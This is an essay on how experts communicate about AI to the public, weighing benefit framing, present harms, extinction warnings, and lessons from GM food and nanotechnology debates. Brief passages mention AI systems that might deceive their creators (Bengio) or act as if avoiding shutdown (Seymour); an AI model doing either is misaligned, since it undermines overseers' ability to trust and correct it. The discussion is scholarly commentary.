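Li describes AI's uses in her account of hospital care and promotes AI when she calls for a "positive attitude." In an interview before she took her latest job, she asked people to stop using the word "replace" and to think of AI as enhancing humans, according to ifeng's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026). She added that this was at least what she hoped AI would be. That is a fair hope, but employers decide whether to replace people with AI, and avoiding the word won't reassure a worker who expects to be replaced.

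Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, goes much further. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) describes him as certain that a techno-utopia is coming, as certain as the "doomers" are of the opposite. In a Fortune commentary, *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) flatly denies that humanity's death is coming and promises "the most magical age in human history". Li also rejects talk of extinction, but she told Frueh that AI could spread disinformation, deepen bias and cause painful changes in the labour market. Anyone who thinks extinction is a real possibility will still hear her as denying the most serious risk.

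Some industry leaders say that talk of doom is harmful. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast in January 2026 that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world, and that they were scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer. Li makes a related argument that such talk distracts from policy work. Both claims are about the effects of warnings, and they could be true even if the warnings are accurate.

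### Usefulness and approval

People who favour talking about uses can cite surveys that link perceived usefulness with approval. In a study published in 2025, Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate 71 statements about what AI might do, from medical care to warfare. Perceived benefit was a stronger predictor than perceived risk of how much value people saw in a scenario, with standardised coefficients of about 0.7 and −0.5. But judging something beneficial is nearly the same as judging it valuable, so a close link between the two is not surprising.

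Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, avoided some of that overlap. They analysed telephone interviews from June 2023 in which 1,506 people in Germany said whether they saw AI developments as a risk, an opportunity or both. The table shows how the answers varied with agreement that AI will make everyday life easier.

| AI will make life easier | Opportunity | Risk | Both |
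|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 15% | 66% | 18% |
| Somewhat disagree | 27% | 49% | 24% |
| Somewhat agree | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| Strongly agree | 68% | 15% | 18% |

*Source: Cremaschi and colleagues.*

The figures come from a Bayesian network, a model that links variables with arrows and gives the probability of each answer depending on the answers that point to it. To measure how closely a belief *X* goes with a view *Y*, Cremaschi and colleagues used the Sobol index:

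*S* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*)

The top line measures how much the average view differs between people who gave different answers about *X*, and the bottom line measures how much views differ overall. The belief that AI will make life easier accounted for 49.6% of the variation in whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity, while fear that AI will become uncontrollable accounted for only 6.1%. Because the variables overlap, the four largest shares add up to more than 100% and don't measure separate causal contributions.

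Cremaschi and colleagues conclude that personally relevant benefits "play a dominant role in shaping overall attitudes". Their network doesn't establish that, and its arrow in fact runs the other way, from the overall view of AI to the belief that it will make life easier. Someone who already likes AI may simply expect more from it. For two variables taken alone, the data cannot settle the direction, because

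P(view) × P(easier | view) = P(easier) × P(view | easier)

Both directions give the same probability for every combination of answers. A larger network can sometimes favour one direction, but only if we assume it includes every important common cause. Interest in AI is one common cause already in the network, with arrows to both variables. People who enjoy technology may find AI handy and approve of it without either opinion causing the other.

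Even if believing that AI makes life easier does cause people to approve of it, a speaker would still have to change that belief. If the whole difference between "somewhat disagree" and "somewhat agree" were causal, moving one person from the first answer to the second would raise the chance that they see AI as an opportunity by 24 points. A talk that moved one listener in ten would then raise the audience's average by 2.4 points. The effect could be smaller, because people may be persuaded by using AI themselves and not by hearing from an expert. To measure it, researchers have to give positive articles to randomly chosen readers.

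### Who is talking, and who pays

Many people who talk about uses have something to sell. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* that the chipmaker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs, the company Li co-founded, for $8.2 billion. Li joins AMD as chief scientist under the deal, according to Dina (2026) in *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*. Cuéllar's co-authors included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and John Hennessy, who chaired Google's parent company, Alphabet. Li can reply that she complained about both anxiety and utopian expectations in spring 2024, long before AMD's offer. But World Labs had raised $1 billion in February 2026, so she already had a large stake when she told Bloomberg that everybody loses from a backlash. Her arguments may still be right. The sensible response is to ask such speakers where their product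 fails and to look for a test by someone who doesn't profit from the product.

Critics may also suspect that positive talk about AI is meant to prevent regulation. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, opposed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. But members of the public seem able to find AI useful and still want rules for it. In the German data, 90% of respondents favoured legal requirements for AI, and the belief that AI will make life easier explained almost none of the variation in their answers.

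A more difficult objection is that the people who hear about the benefits may not be the ones who get them. A commenter on Schneier's blog, K.S., asked whether the essay was "a call for more rose-coloured glasses", arguing that AI moves income from workers to owners of capital. Li largely accepts the premise. She told Frueh that higher productivity "doesn't automatically translate into shared prosperity", and according to Huxiu's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), she is most pained to see teachers left behind. Energy poses the same problem. Cuéllar and colleagues put AI's share of the world's electricity use at under a quarter of 1% in 2024, but that figure doesn't address the concerns of someone who lives beside a data centre and worries about the local water supply. A speaker who names a specific use can at least say who benefits and who is harmed, which is much harder to do for "AI" in general, and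 an honest description has to include both groups if they differ.

Finally, some speakers talk about AI's uses in medicine and education while privately believing that it may kill everyone. Li, by contrast, says openly that she thinks such fears are overblown, and Cuéllar and colleagues tell their readers that they are leaving AGI aside. Whether a speaker who does believe in the danger should mention it depends largely on what the audience has to decide. A doctor choosing software for medical notes needs to know its error rate, and the speaker's views on superintelligence would not help. But a legislator deciding how strictly to regulate the most capable models does need those views, and would have good reason to feel deceived on learning later that an expert who sounded optimistic at the hearing had thought extinction a serious possibility.

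## The case for talking about harms happening now

People who want experts to talk first about AI's current harms can hold opposite views about extinction. Sceptics think talk of extinction is speculation that flatters AI companies, and would rather discuss documented harms, such as wrongful arrests. Some people who fear extinction give the same advice for tactical reasons. They doubt that warnings about the end of humanity move anyone, so they want campaigners to talk about jobs and children.

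### The sceptics' case

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the sceptics' case soon after Geoffrey Hinton began to warn publicly about AI. They complained of "sci-fi" posing as science and pointed out that experts had been warning for years about risks that were already here. In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They also wrote that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Price (2024) quotes this passage in *Big bang, low bar* to rebut it.

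Alex Hanna, who studies the labour behind AI systems, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, listed many present harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). Besides wrongful arrests, they named deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that subjects workers to wage theft. Building the systems also does harm. Companies train them on the work of artists and authors without paying, and hire contractors to label data, which is repetitive and often traumatic work. Employers also lay off people in steady jobs, then rehire them for less money to correct the software's output.

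Hanna and Bender also distrust the evidence that AI is very powerful, since much of it comes from companies that won't let others check it. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but would not describe that data. People who warn of extinction cite such papers, and so, in Hanna and Bender's view, they rely on industry hype as evidence.

The list of harms has held up better than the description of the technology. Hanna and Bender compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, with no ability to reason. That comparison doesn't fit Mythos, a model Anthropic had by April 2026 that could find new vulnerabilities in decades-old software, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. A wrongful arrest is just as wrong when the software is capable, but anyone who dismissed the risk of extinction because the machines were too stupid now needs another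 reason.

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat has them. Researchers describe a model as wanting something because this helps them predict what it will do. Seymour thinks they then forget that the "goal" is their own description and treat it as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. This is a reasonable warning about language, but it proves less than Seymour thinks. A thermostat still changes the temperature of a house, and a system that reliably behaved as if it wanted to stay on could do damage whatever was happening inside it.

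Many sceptics also think that talk of extinction draws attention away from everything else. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) puts it as a question: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which academic ethicists made the same complaint. Survey experiments can test this claim because it is about how audiences react.

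In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an Intercept column from the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Lennard (2026) argues that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" for chief executives to avoid dealing with known harms, whether or not they believe their own warnings. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because Americans of all political persuasions were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. The warnings are convenient, but that doesn't explain why the executives gave them, and there is a simpler reason for the timing. Coxon had resigned days earlier, and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown followed alarming demonstrations of what AI models could do in cybersecurity.

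### The same advice from people who fear extinction

Noah Smith, who writes about economics, comes close to the tactical argument in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026). He takes the danger seriously but thinks people won't believe in it until it happens. Chemists knew how to make a bomb from fertiliser long before Timothy McVeigh blew up a building with one in 1995, but nobody treated fertiliser as a terrorism risk until then. He therefore wants AI companies to talk about terrorists who use AI to make a "super-Covid virus", since people have already lived through terrorism and a pandemic.

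Jobs and children are even closer to people's daily lives. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, says a growing number of Americans are rejecting AI because of warnings about jobs, rising electricity bills and the danger to kids. Smith, who is advising companies that want customers, calls the industry's talk of lost jobs "a huge own goal", but the same talk helps campaigners who want to restrain those companies. Message tests are needed to show whether jobs and children move people more than extinction does.

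Smith's premise looks doubtful, because the Yahoo News survey suggests that many Americans already believe in the danger. A stronger version of the tactical argument is that people believe the warning but do nothing about it, perhaps because they don't know what they could do.

Sceptics and tacticians could run the same campaign for years without noticing that they disagree. Suppose it succeeds, and a state bans companion chatbots for children and compensates workers who lose their jobs to AI. The sceptics now have what they wanted, while the tacticians have gained allies and some practice in regulating AI, but superintelligence is no less dangerous. Parents who joined to protect their children may also feel used when they learn what the organisers feared most. The tacticians can avoid this by telling parents about that fear at the start, in a sentence or two.

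The tactician and the sceptic would also change their minds in response to different evidence. If an experiment found that extinction warnings move people to act, the tactician should go back to giving them, but the sceptic would still have no reason to give them. Good evidence that AI could soon escape human control should make the sceptic reconsider, but it would only confirm what the tactician already thinks.

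### Do warnings sell AI?

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, explains how warnings of catastrophe might help AI companies. The warnings imply that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, so investors will pay for a share in it and customers will assume it can do small jobs for them. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," Serazio writes. Seymour calls this "criti-hype," a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it.

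Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model's behaviour but left out the human prompts and interventions involved. Companies publish such documents voluntarily, and the article suggests they may do so because fear is "the best advertising money can't buy".

One accusation is that companies warn about AI *in order to* sell it, and another is that warnings help to sell AI whatever the speaker intends. Many people who warn have no AI product to sell. Hinton gave up a job at Google, Yoshua Bengio runs a non-profit, and Stuart Russell is a professor at Berkeley. Their warnings are good evidence that the fear isn't a marketing invention, but they aren't evidence against the second accusation, which is the only one of the two that Serazio and Seymour make. Serazio says the warnings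 are part of the sell "intentional or not", and Seymour accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger speak in good faith.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the one-sentence statement of May 2023, argued that industry leaders who believed in an imminent danger should shut down their data centres. Smith answers that each company fears a less scrupulous rival will develop the technology first. That fear could be sincere, but it would also be a convenient excuse for a company with no intention of stopping. Sam Altman's record gives critics firmer evidence. He wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but Platformer reports that OpenAI has since lobbied against a California safety bill and to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

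To find out whether warnings help to sell AI, a researcher could describe the same product to two random groups of customers, include the maker's extinction warning for only one of them, and ask everyone what they would pay. The average difference is then

effect on price = *a* × *b* + *c*

where *a* is how much the warning raises people's estimate of the product's power, *b* is how much more they will pay for each extra point of power, and *c* is everything else the warning does, such as frightening them or making them distrust the company. Serazio's mechanism is *a* × *b*. Suppose the warning raises perceived power by half a point, each point is worth $2 a month, and fear takes off $1.50. Then the warning *lowers* the price by 50 cents, even though every step of the mechanism works. The advertising argument needs *a* × *b* to be larger than the fear, and the same test with fund managers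 would show whether it is larger for investors. Internal marketing plans would be better evidence about motives.

The limited evidence from investors doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic, the company best known for its warnings, had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). So warnings haven't scared investors off, but that doesn't show that they attracted them. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk section runs to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is a poor example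 of a sales pitch. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays the danger down "quite a lot" so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company. If Anthropic's executives thought warnings of extinction helped sell shares, they would presumably have emphasized the danger instead.

Technology stocks moved in different directions on September 14, 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Nvidia fell more than 3% that morning and an index of chipmakers almost 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1% and 2%, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. The Nasdaq closed only 0.56% lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Oil prices and interest rates were also worrying investors. The day is a poor test of how investors respond to a warning alone, mainly because Amodei had combined his with a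 proposal to slow down, which would cut orders for chips however impressive the danger made AI look. Anthropic and OpenAI also had no publicly traded shares.

AI companies seem to disagree about whether fear wins customers. In April 2026 Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" for Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time". At that point Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $30 billion and OpenAI $25 billion. Dresser claimed that accounting methods inflated Anthropic's figure by $8 billion, which would put OpenAI ahead. Businesses may in any case have bought Anthropic's models because they were good.

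OpenAI was also trying to calm the public that month. After a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, said the industry needed to explain why AI would be good for people and their families. These were partly responses to violence, and the suspect had written a manifesto about extinction. Still, a company that thought fear was winning it customers would have had a reason not to reassure the public. AI companies' television advertisements are calm too. Serazio studied more than seventy and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. Such advertisements suggest letting AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. When AI companies pay for the message, they mostly seem to prefer making AI look harmless. The argument that warnings work as advertising may still be right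 about some investors, but there is little evidence that companies win over the public this way.

### Price's reply to Nature

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks the editors of Nature made an elementary mistake about risk. Price and the historian Matthew Connelly first replied in July 2023, in *Nature and the Machines*, and Price published a revised version alone the following year. The principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price calls this "big bang, low bar". It can be written as

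*p*\* = *k* / *L*

where *L* is the number of lives at stake, *k* is the largest expected loss we are willing to ignore, and *p*\* is the probability below which we can ignore the danger.

Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. With eight billion lives at stake instead of seven, *p*\* is over a billion times smaller. For a more practical standard, Price takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of extinction.

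The warnings can matter even to sceptics who don't trust the people giving them. Suppose a listener thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Hubinger's 10% is right, and that otherwise the risk is zero. The listener's own estimate is then 1 in 10,000, a thousand times Price's bar. The comparison is loose, since a flight lasts hours and Hubinger's estimate covers a decade. To ignore the danger, a sceptic has to be almost perfectly certain that the warnings are wrong, and Price doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to be that sure.

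One objection is that the principle would forbid nearly everything, because somebody can always imagine an enormous disaster. Price replies that the probabilities scientists give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That answers the objection for people who accept those scientists as experts on the question. Hanna and Bender don't, and they would add that false alarms do harm if they draw attention away from people AI already harms. The principle also leaves open how much attention the danger deserves and who should give it. For example, a government could pay for research on extinction while most scientists who speak to the public talk about wrongful arrests.

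Price wants people to pay attention to both kinds of risk, because good regulation must address both and today's decisions limit what people can do later. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also thought that people who worry about doomsday should talk about present harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, which is sceptical of that risk, argues that work on present problems can guard against later catastrophes, since even a flawed and not very intelligent system could kill millions if connected to nuclear weapons.

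### What developers work on

If experts talked in public about the problems they work on, they might talk less about extinction. Alex Reisner covered the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, for The Atlantic. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* quotes his main finding, that many developers think about AI's "most tangible problems" while "imagined ones" dominate the public conversation, including what the most prominent developers say. One reporter at one conference can't establish what thousands of researchers work on, but the UCL survey of researchers' worries gave a similar picture.

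The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote at NeurIPS 2025 to a crowd of nearly 10,000 on whether people were having the wrong nightmares about AI, according to Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025). An audience member complained that researchers already knew about the immediate risks Tufekci had raised, such as chatbot addiction. Tufekci answered, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." Both could be right, because researchers can know about a problem and still not mention it to journalists.

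Reisner cited Bengio as an example of a prominent developer with the wrong priorities. Bengio worried that AI systems might one day deceive their creators and that powerful people might use them to sway public opinion. He put the catastrophic harms three to 20 years away and, Reisner noted, did not mention that fake videos were already affecting public debate. Mentioning them would have helped Bengio's own case, because fake videos are an early and visible form of the political manipulation he fears, and an audience that has seen one would find the rest of the warning easier to follow.

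## The case for listening first, and the record of earlier technologies

Someone who warns of extinction, describes a hospital program or lists wrongful arrests has already decided what the audience should think about. Many scholars of science communication want experts to start instead with public dialogue, an organised discussion in which non-specialists question experts and which is meant to affect decisions. In their view, experts tend to ask how dangerous or useful a technology is, while other people also want to know who controls it, who gains from it and who will answer for its failures.

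Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, set out the reasons for involving the public. People have a moral claim to take part in decisions that affect them, they often know things about local conditions that experts don't, and they can obstruct policies they weren't consulted on. When the science is uncertain, experts also rely partly on their own values, which have no more authority than anyone else's. A computer scientist can estimate how often a hiring program turns away good applicants, but the applicants have at least as much standing to judge whether cheaper hiring justifies those rejections.

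There is some evidence that people care about control. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports a summer 2003 survey of 1,363 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food. 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate it, 80% wanted organisations separate from industry to do so, and only 19% felt confident that the government regulated it adequately. But respondents were agreeing with statements the researchers had written, so we can't tell how many would have raised the subject themselves. 81% thought the general public should be involved in decisions about GM food, but only 45% wanted to be consulted personally.

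### How the deficit model lost support

The deficit model gained ground in the 1980s. Surveys showed that Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science, and scientists worried that public scepticism would lead to funding cuts. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) summarises the model as attributing opposition to nuclear power to "ignorance, superstition and fear". On this view, better explanations should reduce the opposition.

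Allum and colleagues tested whether people who know more are in fact more favourable. They reanalysed 193 national surveys from 40 countries, most of them European, carried out from 1989 onwards. The surveys included short quizzes, which asked for example whether lasers work by focusing sound waves (they don't) and whether ordinary tomatoes contain genes (they do). For each combination of quiz and attitude, the researchers fitted the equation

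attitude = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × knowledge + *b*₂ × gender + *b*₃ × age + *b*₄ × education + error

and then pooled the 499 resulting values of *b*₁. The average was 0.08, so a person whose knowledge was one standard deviation higher had an attitude 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. On the seven-point scale of the Wisconsin survey about AI, that would be about an eighth of a point.

The average conceals some variation. General knowledge predicted attitudes to science in general rather better, with a coefficient of 0.136. For attitudes to GM food, the model's estimates are

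general science quiz: 0.136 − 0.105 = 0.031

biology quiz: 0.136 − 0.105 − 0.051 + 0.093 = 0.073

where −0.105 is the adjustment for asking about GM food, −0.051 the adjustment for using a biology quiz, and 0.093 the extra effect when the quiz and the attitude concern the same subject. Relevant knowledge therefore mattered more than twice as much as general knowledge, but still very little. Even if the whole link were causal, a campaign that raised a country's knowledge of biology by a full standard deviation, which would be an extraordinary success, would improve its view of GM food by less than a tenth of one.

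Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found a positive correlation between knowledge of science and attitudes to science in 143 of 144 countries. But people who already like science may learn more of it, so the correlation doesn't establish that teaching changes attitudes.

Events also weakened support for the deficit model in Britain. Rowe and colleagues describe the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", in the mid-1990s as a turning point. In 2000 a House of Lords committee reported a crisis of trust in how the government made decisions about science, and officials who had blamed a lack of knowledge began to blame a lack of trust. This new explanation can become another form of the deficit model, because an official who asks only how to restore trust still assumes that the fault lies with the public, and may never ask whether the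 government deserved to be trusted.

### Balanced information about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, which makes materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, once looked like a good case for explaining more. Most Americans had heard little about it, and those who had heard more liked it better. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 experiment that tested whether information caused the approval. About 1,500 US adults read only a brief definition. Another 350 or so also read one paragraph on benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new medical treatments, and one on risks, such as materials that might be harmful to breathe in and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then rated nanotechnology on a four-point scale, where higher numbers mean that benefits outweigh risks.

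The researchers also measured people's values. Hierarchical individualists defend markets and established authority, while egalitarian communitarians care more about equality and put the group before the individual. The table gives the average ratings.

| | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

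*Source: Braman and colleagues.*

The information left the overall average unchanged, but one group became more favourable and the other less so after reading the same two paragraphs. Braman and colleagues think people find it easier to believe that an activity is safe when they approve of it, so someone who resents big business will take the possible harms more seriously than someone who admires it.

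The researchers use the word "polarise", which is rather strong for a gap of about a quarter of a point. They also used a one-sided statistical test, which is more lenient than the usual kind. The result is still a useful warning to anyone testing messages about AI, because an average effect of zero can mean that a message had no effect on anyone or that it shifted people in opposite directions.

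The experiment gives better evidence that familiarity did not cause approval. In the group that read only the definition, 81% of those familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar people were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, which knowing about nanotechnology can hardly explain. They were more likely to be men, and were better educated and more individualistic. *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, the Cultural Cognition Project's summary of its later article in Nature Nanotechnology, concludes that commentators who expected familiarity to reassure people were "confusing cause and effect".

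The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Experts are far more optimistic about it than the public, but learning what experts know wouldn't necessarily lead the public to share their view, since people who already liked the technology were more likely to make a career of it.

### Confident opponents of GM food

Some people with a knowledge deficit don't think they have one. Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, asked Americans how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, then tested their scientific knowledge with statements such as "All plants and animals have DNA". In the main survey on GM food, which had 501 participants, each step up the seven-point scale of opposition went with a score 1.35 points lower on the science test, which ran from −45 to 45, and a self-rating of understanding about a quarter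 of a point higher out of seven. Between the mildest and the most extreme opponents, that comes to about eight points less on the test and a self-rating a point and a half higher.

This revives the deficit model in one respect, because the extreme opponents did know less. But it doesn't show that teaching them would change their minds, and people who think they already understand a subject are unlikely to come to a lesson. The link between opposition and low knowledge was also weaker in France and Germany, which may help to explain why Allum and colleagues, with mostly European surveys, found so little connection. Fernbach and colleagues found no such pattern in attitudes to climate change, and suggest that political loyalty may matter more than knowledge once an issue has become partisan.

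### GM Nation?

Britain's government tried listening on a large scale in 2003, when it held a public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops called *GM Nation?*. Campaigners had attacked trial plots of the crops, and retailers had taken a GM tomato paste off their shelves. In 2001 an advisory commission recommended a public debate before ministers decided whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The government agreed the following year and promised to listen. Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, describe how it worked.

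In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops to learn how ordinary people approached GM crops, so that they could build the debate around those people's concerns. Each workshop had 16 to 20 people, and eight of the nine were for people with no previous involvement in the subject. The main debate ran for six weeks from June 3, 2003. Anyone could attend the open meetings, which included six large national events and more than 600 small local ones. The organisers estimated that about 20,000 people attended. Participants and visitors to a website returned 36,553 questionnaires. Separately, the organisers recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population for a longer discussion. This group met twice, and in the two weeks between meetings its members researched the subject themselves and kept diaries of what they found.

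The open meetings and questionnaires attracted people who already cared about GM crops, and the evaluators found these participants more negative than the wider public. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared the questionnaires with the survey of 1,363 people that Ipsos reports and found them not fully representative. In the survey, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and 39% did neither. Many people had mixed views. While 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, 56% thought GM crops could benefit people in developing countries.

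A larger sample doesn't fix this problem. If the 36,553 had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about half a percentage point, compared with 2.7 points for 1,363 people. But the margin of error covers only chance. If opponents are more likely to fill in a questionnaire, collecting ten times as many questionnaires doesn't reduce the bias. The volunteers' answers were much better suited to finding out why opponents objected to GM crops than to estimating how many people opposed them, for which they were a poor guide.

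Rowe and colleagues report that after the debate on GM crops, the government set its policy in response to other concerns, "with no clear input from the debate results". Participants had suspected at the time that the debate would have little effect, although they enjoyed the national meetings and mostly thought them fairly run. The evaluators also found that many participants judged the debate by whether they had learned something about GM crops or other people's opinions. Neither the organisers nor the evaluators had listed learning as a criterion for success.

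### What is different about AI

Most people asked about nanotechnology or GM crops had to imagine them. In the nanotechnology experiment, 53% of those who read only the definition had heard nothing at all about it before. About half of US adults now use chatbots, so many people can judge AI from their own experience. An expert who tells them that AI is useless or infallible will contradict what they have seen for themselves. Their opinions are also more settled, so two paragraphs of balanced information would probably change them less.

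The timing is also different, because the British government could ask people about GM crops before farmers grew them commercially, whereas chatbots are already in use. A public dialogue about AI in 2026 can only cover the terms on which companies, schools and employers should use them, and whether developers should build more powerful systems. People also have less chance to refuse AI, since a shopper can leave a tin of GM tomato paste on the shelf but an applicant may not know that software read the application.

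Most people nevertheless apply something like the deficit model to AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, whether people who know more about AI want to use it more. Between 64% and 74% of each group said yes. All 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who understood AI better.

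In seven studies, Tully and colleagues found mostly the reverse. One tested 234 undergraduates with 25 questions about AI, then asked how much they would use a free chatbot for four writing assignments, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each additional correct answer was associated with a score 0.05 points lower, or half a point for ten more correct answers. Another study asked 401 people how often they had used AI tools in the previous six months, and again those who knew less reported more use. This result is harder to dismiss than one based on stated intentions, because using AI ought to teach people something about it, which would produce the opposite pattern.

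A comparison of 27 countries is less convincing. People in countries with more AI talent viewed AI less favourably, but the talent score counts things like AI job titles and online programming activity, which reflect a country's specialists more than its average citizen.

Tully and colleagues propose that people who know less about AI are more drawn to it because it seems magical. A program that writes a love poem seems to do something that requires feelings. People who know how such programs work can see how a machine might write the poem without having any, while others feel awe and want to use it. If they are right, the pattern should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, and in the last study it reversed. Tully and colleagues asked some of the 1,006 participants about tasks that seemed to need such qualities and others about tasks that did not. Each extra correct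 answer lowered the preference for AI over a human by 0.12 points for the first kind of task and raised it by 0.08 points for the second.

The result is consistent with the small positive link that Allum and colleagues found between knowledge of science and favorable attitudes toward it. People who knew less about AI also considered it less capable and less ethical, and feared its effect on humanity more, but they still wanted to use it. Those who knew more had a better opinion of AI but less desire to give it tasks that seem human. A speaker who assumes that heavy use means approval, or that fear will keep people from using AI, is likely to misread the audience.

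Tully and colleagues warn that "efforts to demystify AI may inadvertently reduce its appeal", which goes further than their evidence. They measured what people already knew but didn't teach them anything new. An experiment could test the claim by giving a random half of the participants a lesson on how chatbots work and seeing whether they then used them less than the other half. Even if they did, that might be good for a student who would otherwise have handed in a chatbot's essay without reading it.

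They also suggest that companies could aim their marketing at people who know less and emphasise how magical AI seems. An abstract of the article listed under Longoni at Bocconi University adds that "maintaining an aura of magic around AI could be beneficial for adoption". This advice is hard to reconcile with helping people make informed decisions, though it may be commercially sound. It is also a clear example of what advocates of listening object to, since it treats the public's lack of knowledge as something to exploit.

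### Missing stories and separate sectors

Even before ChatGPT, some scholars thought the most prominent stories about AI left out most of what people might want from it. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics from computing, the social sciences, literature and other fields in the summer of 2020. The interviewees described two dominant kinds of story, one in which AI threatens humanity or people's livelihoods and another in which it solves every problem. They blamed technology companies, the media and science fiction for these stories, and wanted more about ordinary things such as housework, care for the elderly and sorting post.

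They also wanted different people to tell the stories. One interviewee, who has very poor eyesight and will never be able to drive, was eager for self-driving cars, but had a partner who hated the idea. An average of public opinion would hide this kind of disagreement. Another interviewee said that developers of such cars obviously want them, and that the harder task is to ask the people whose lives the cars would change and who have no say.

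The study has an obvious weakness as a case for listening, because Chubb and colleagues asked scholars, not the public, what the public was missing. Part of it is also out of date. One scientist called the idea that AI could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense", saying that AI systems could do only narrow tasks, and almost all the interviewees thought superintelligence belonged in fiction. General-purpose models have since made such confidence untenable. The complaint that a few companies tell most of the stories about AI, and profit from them, has held up much better.

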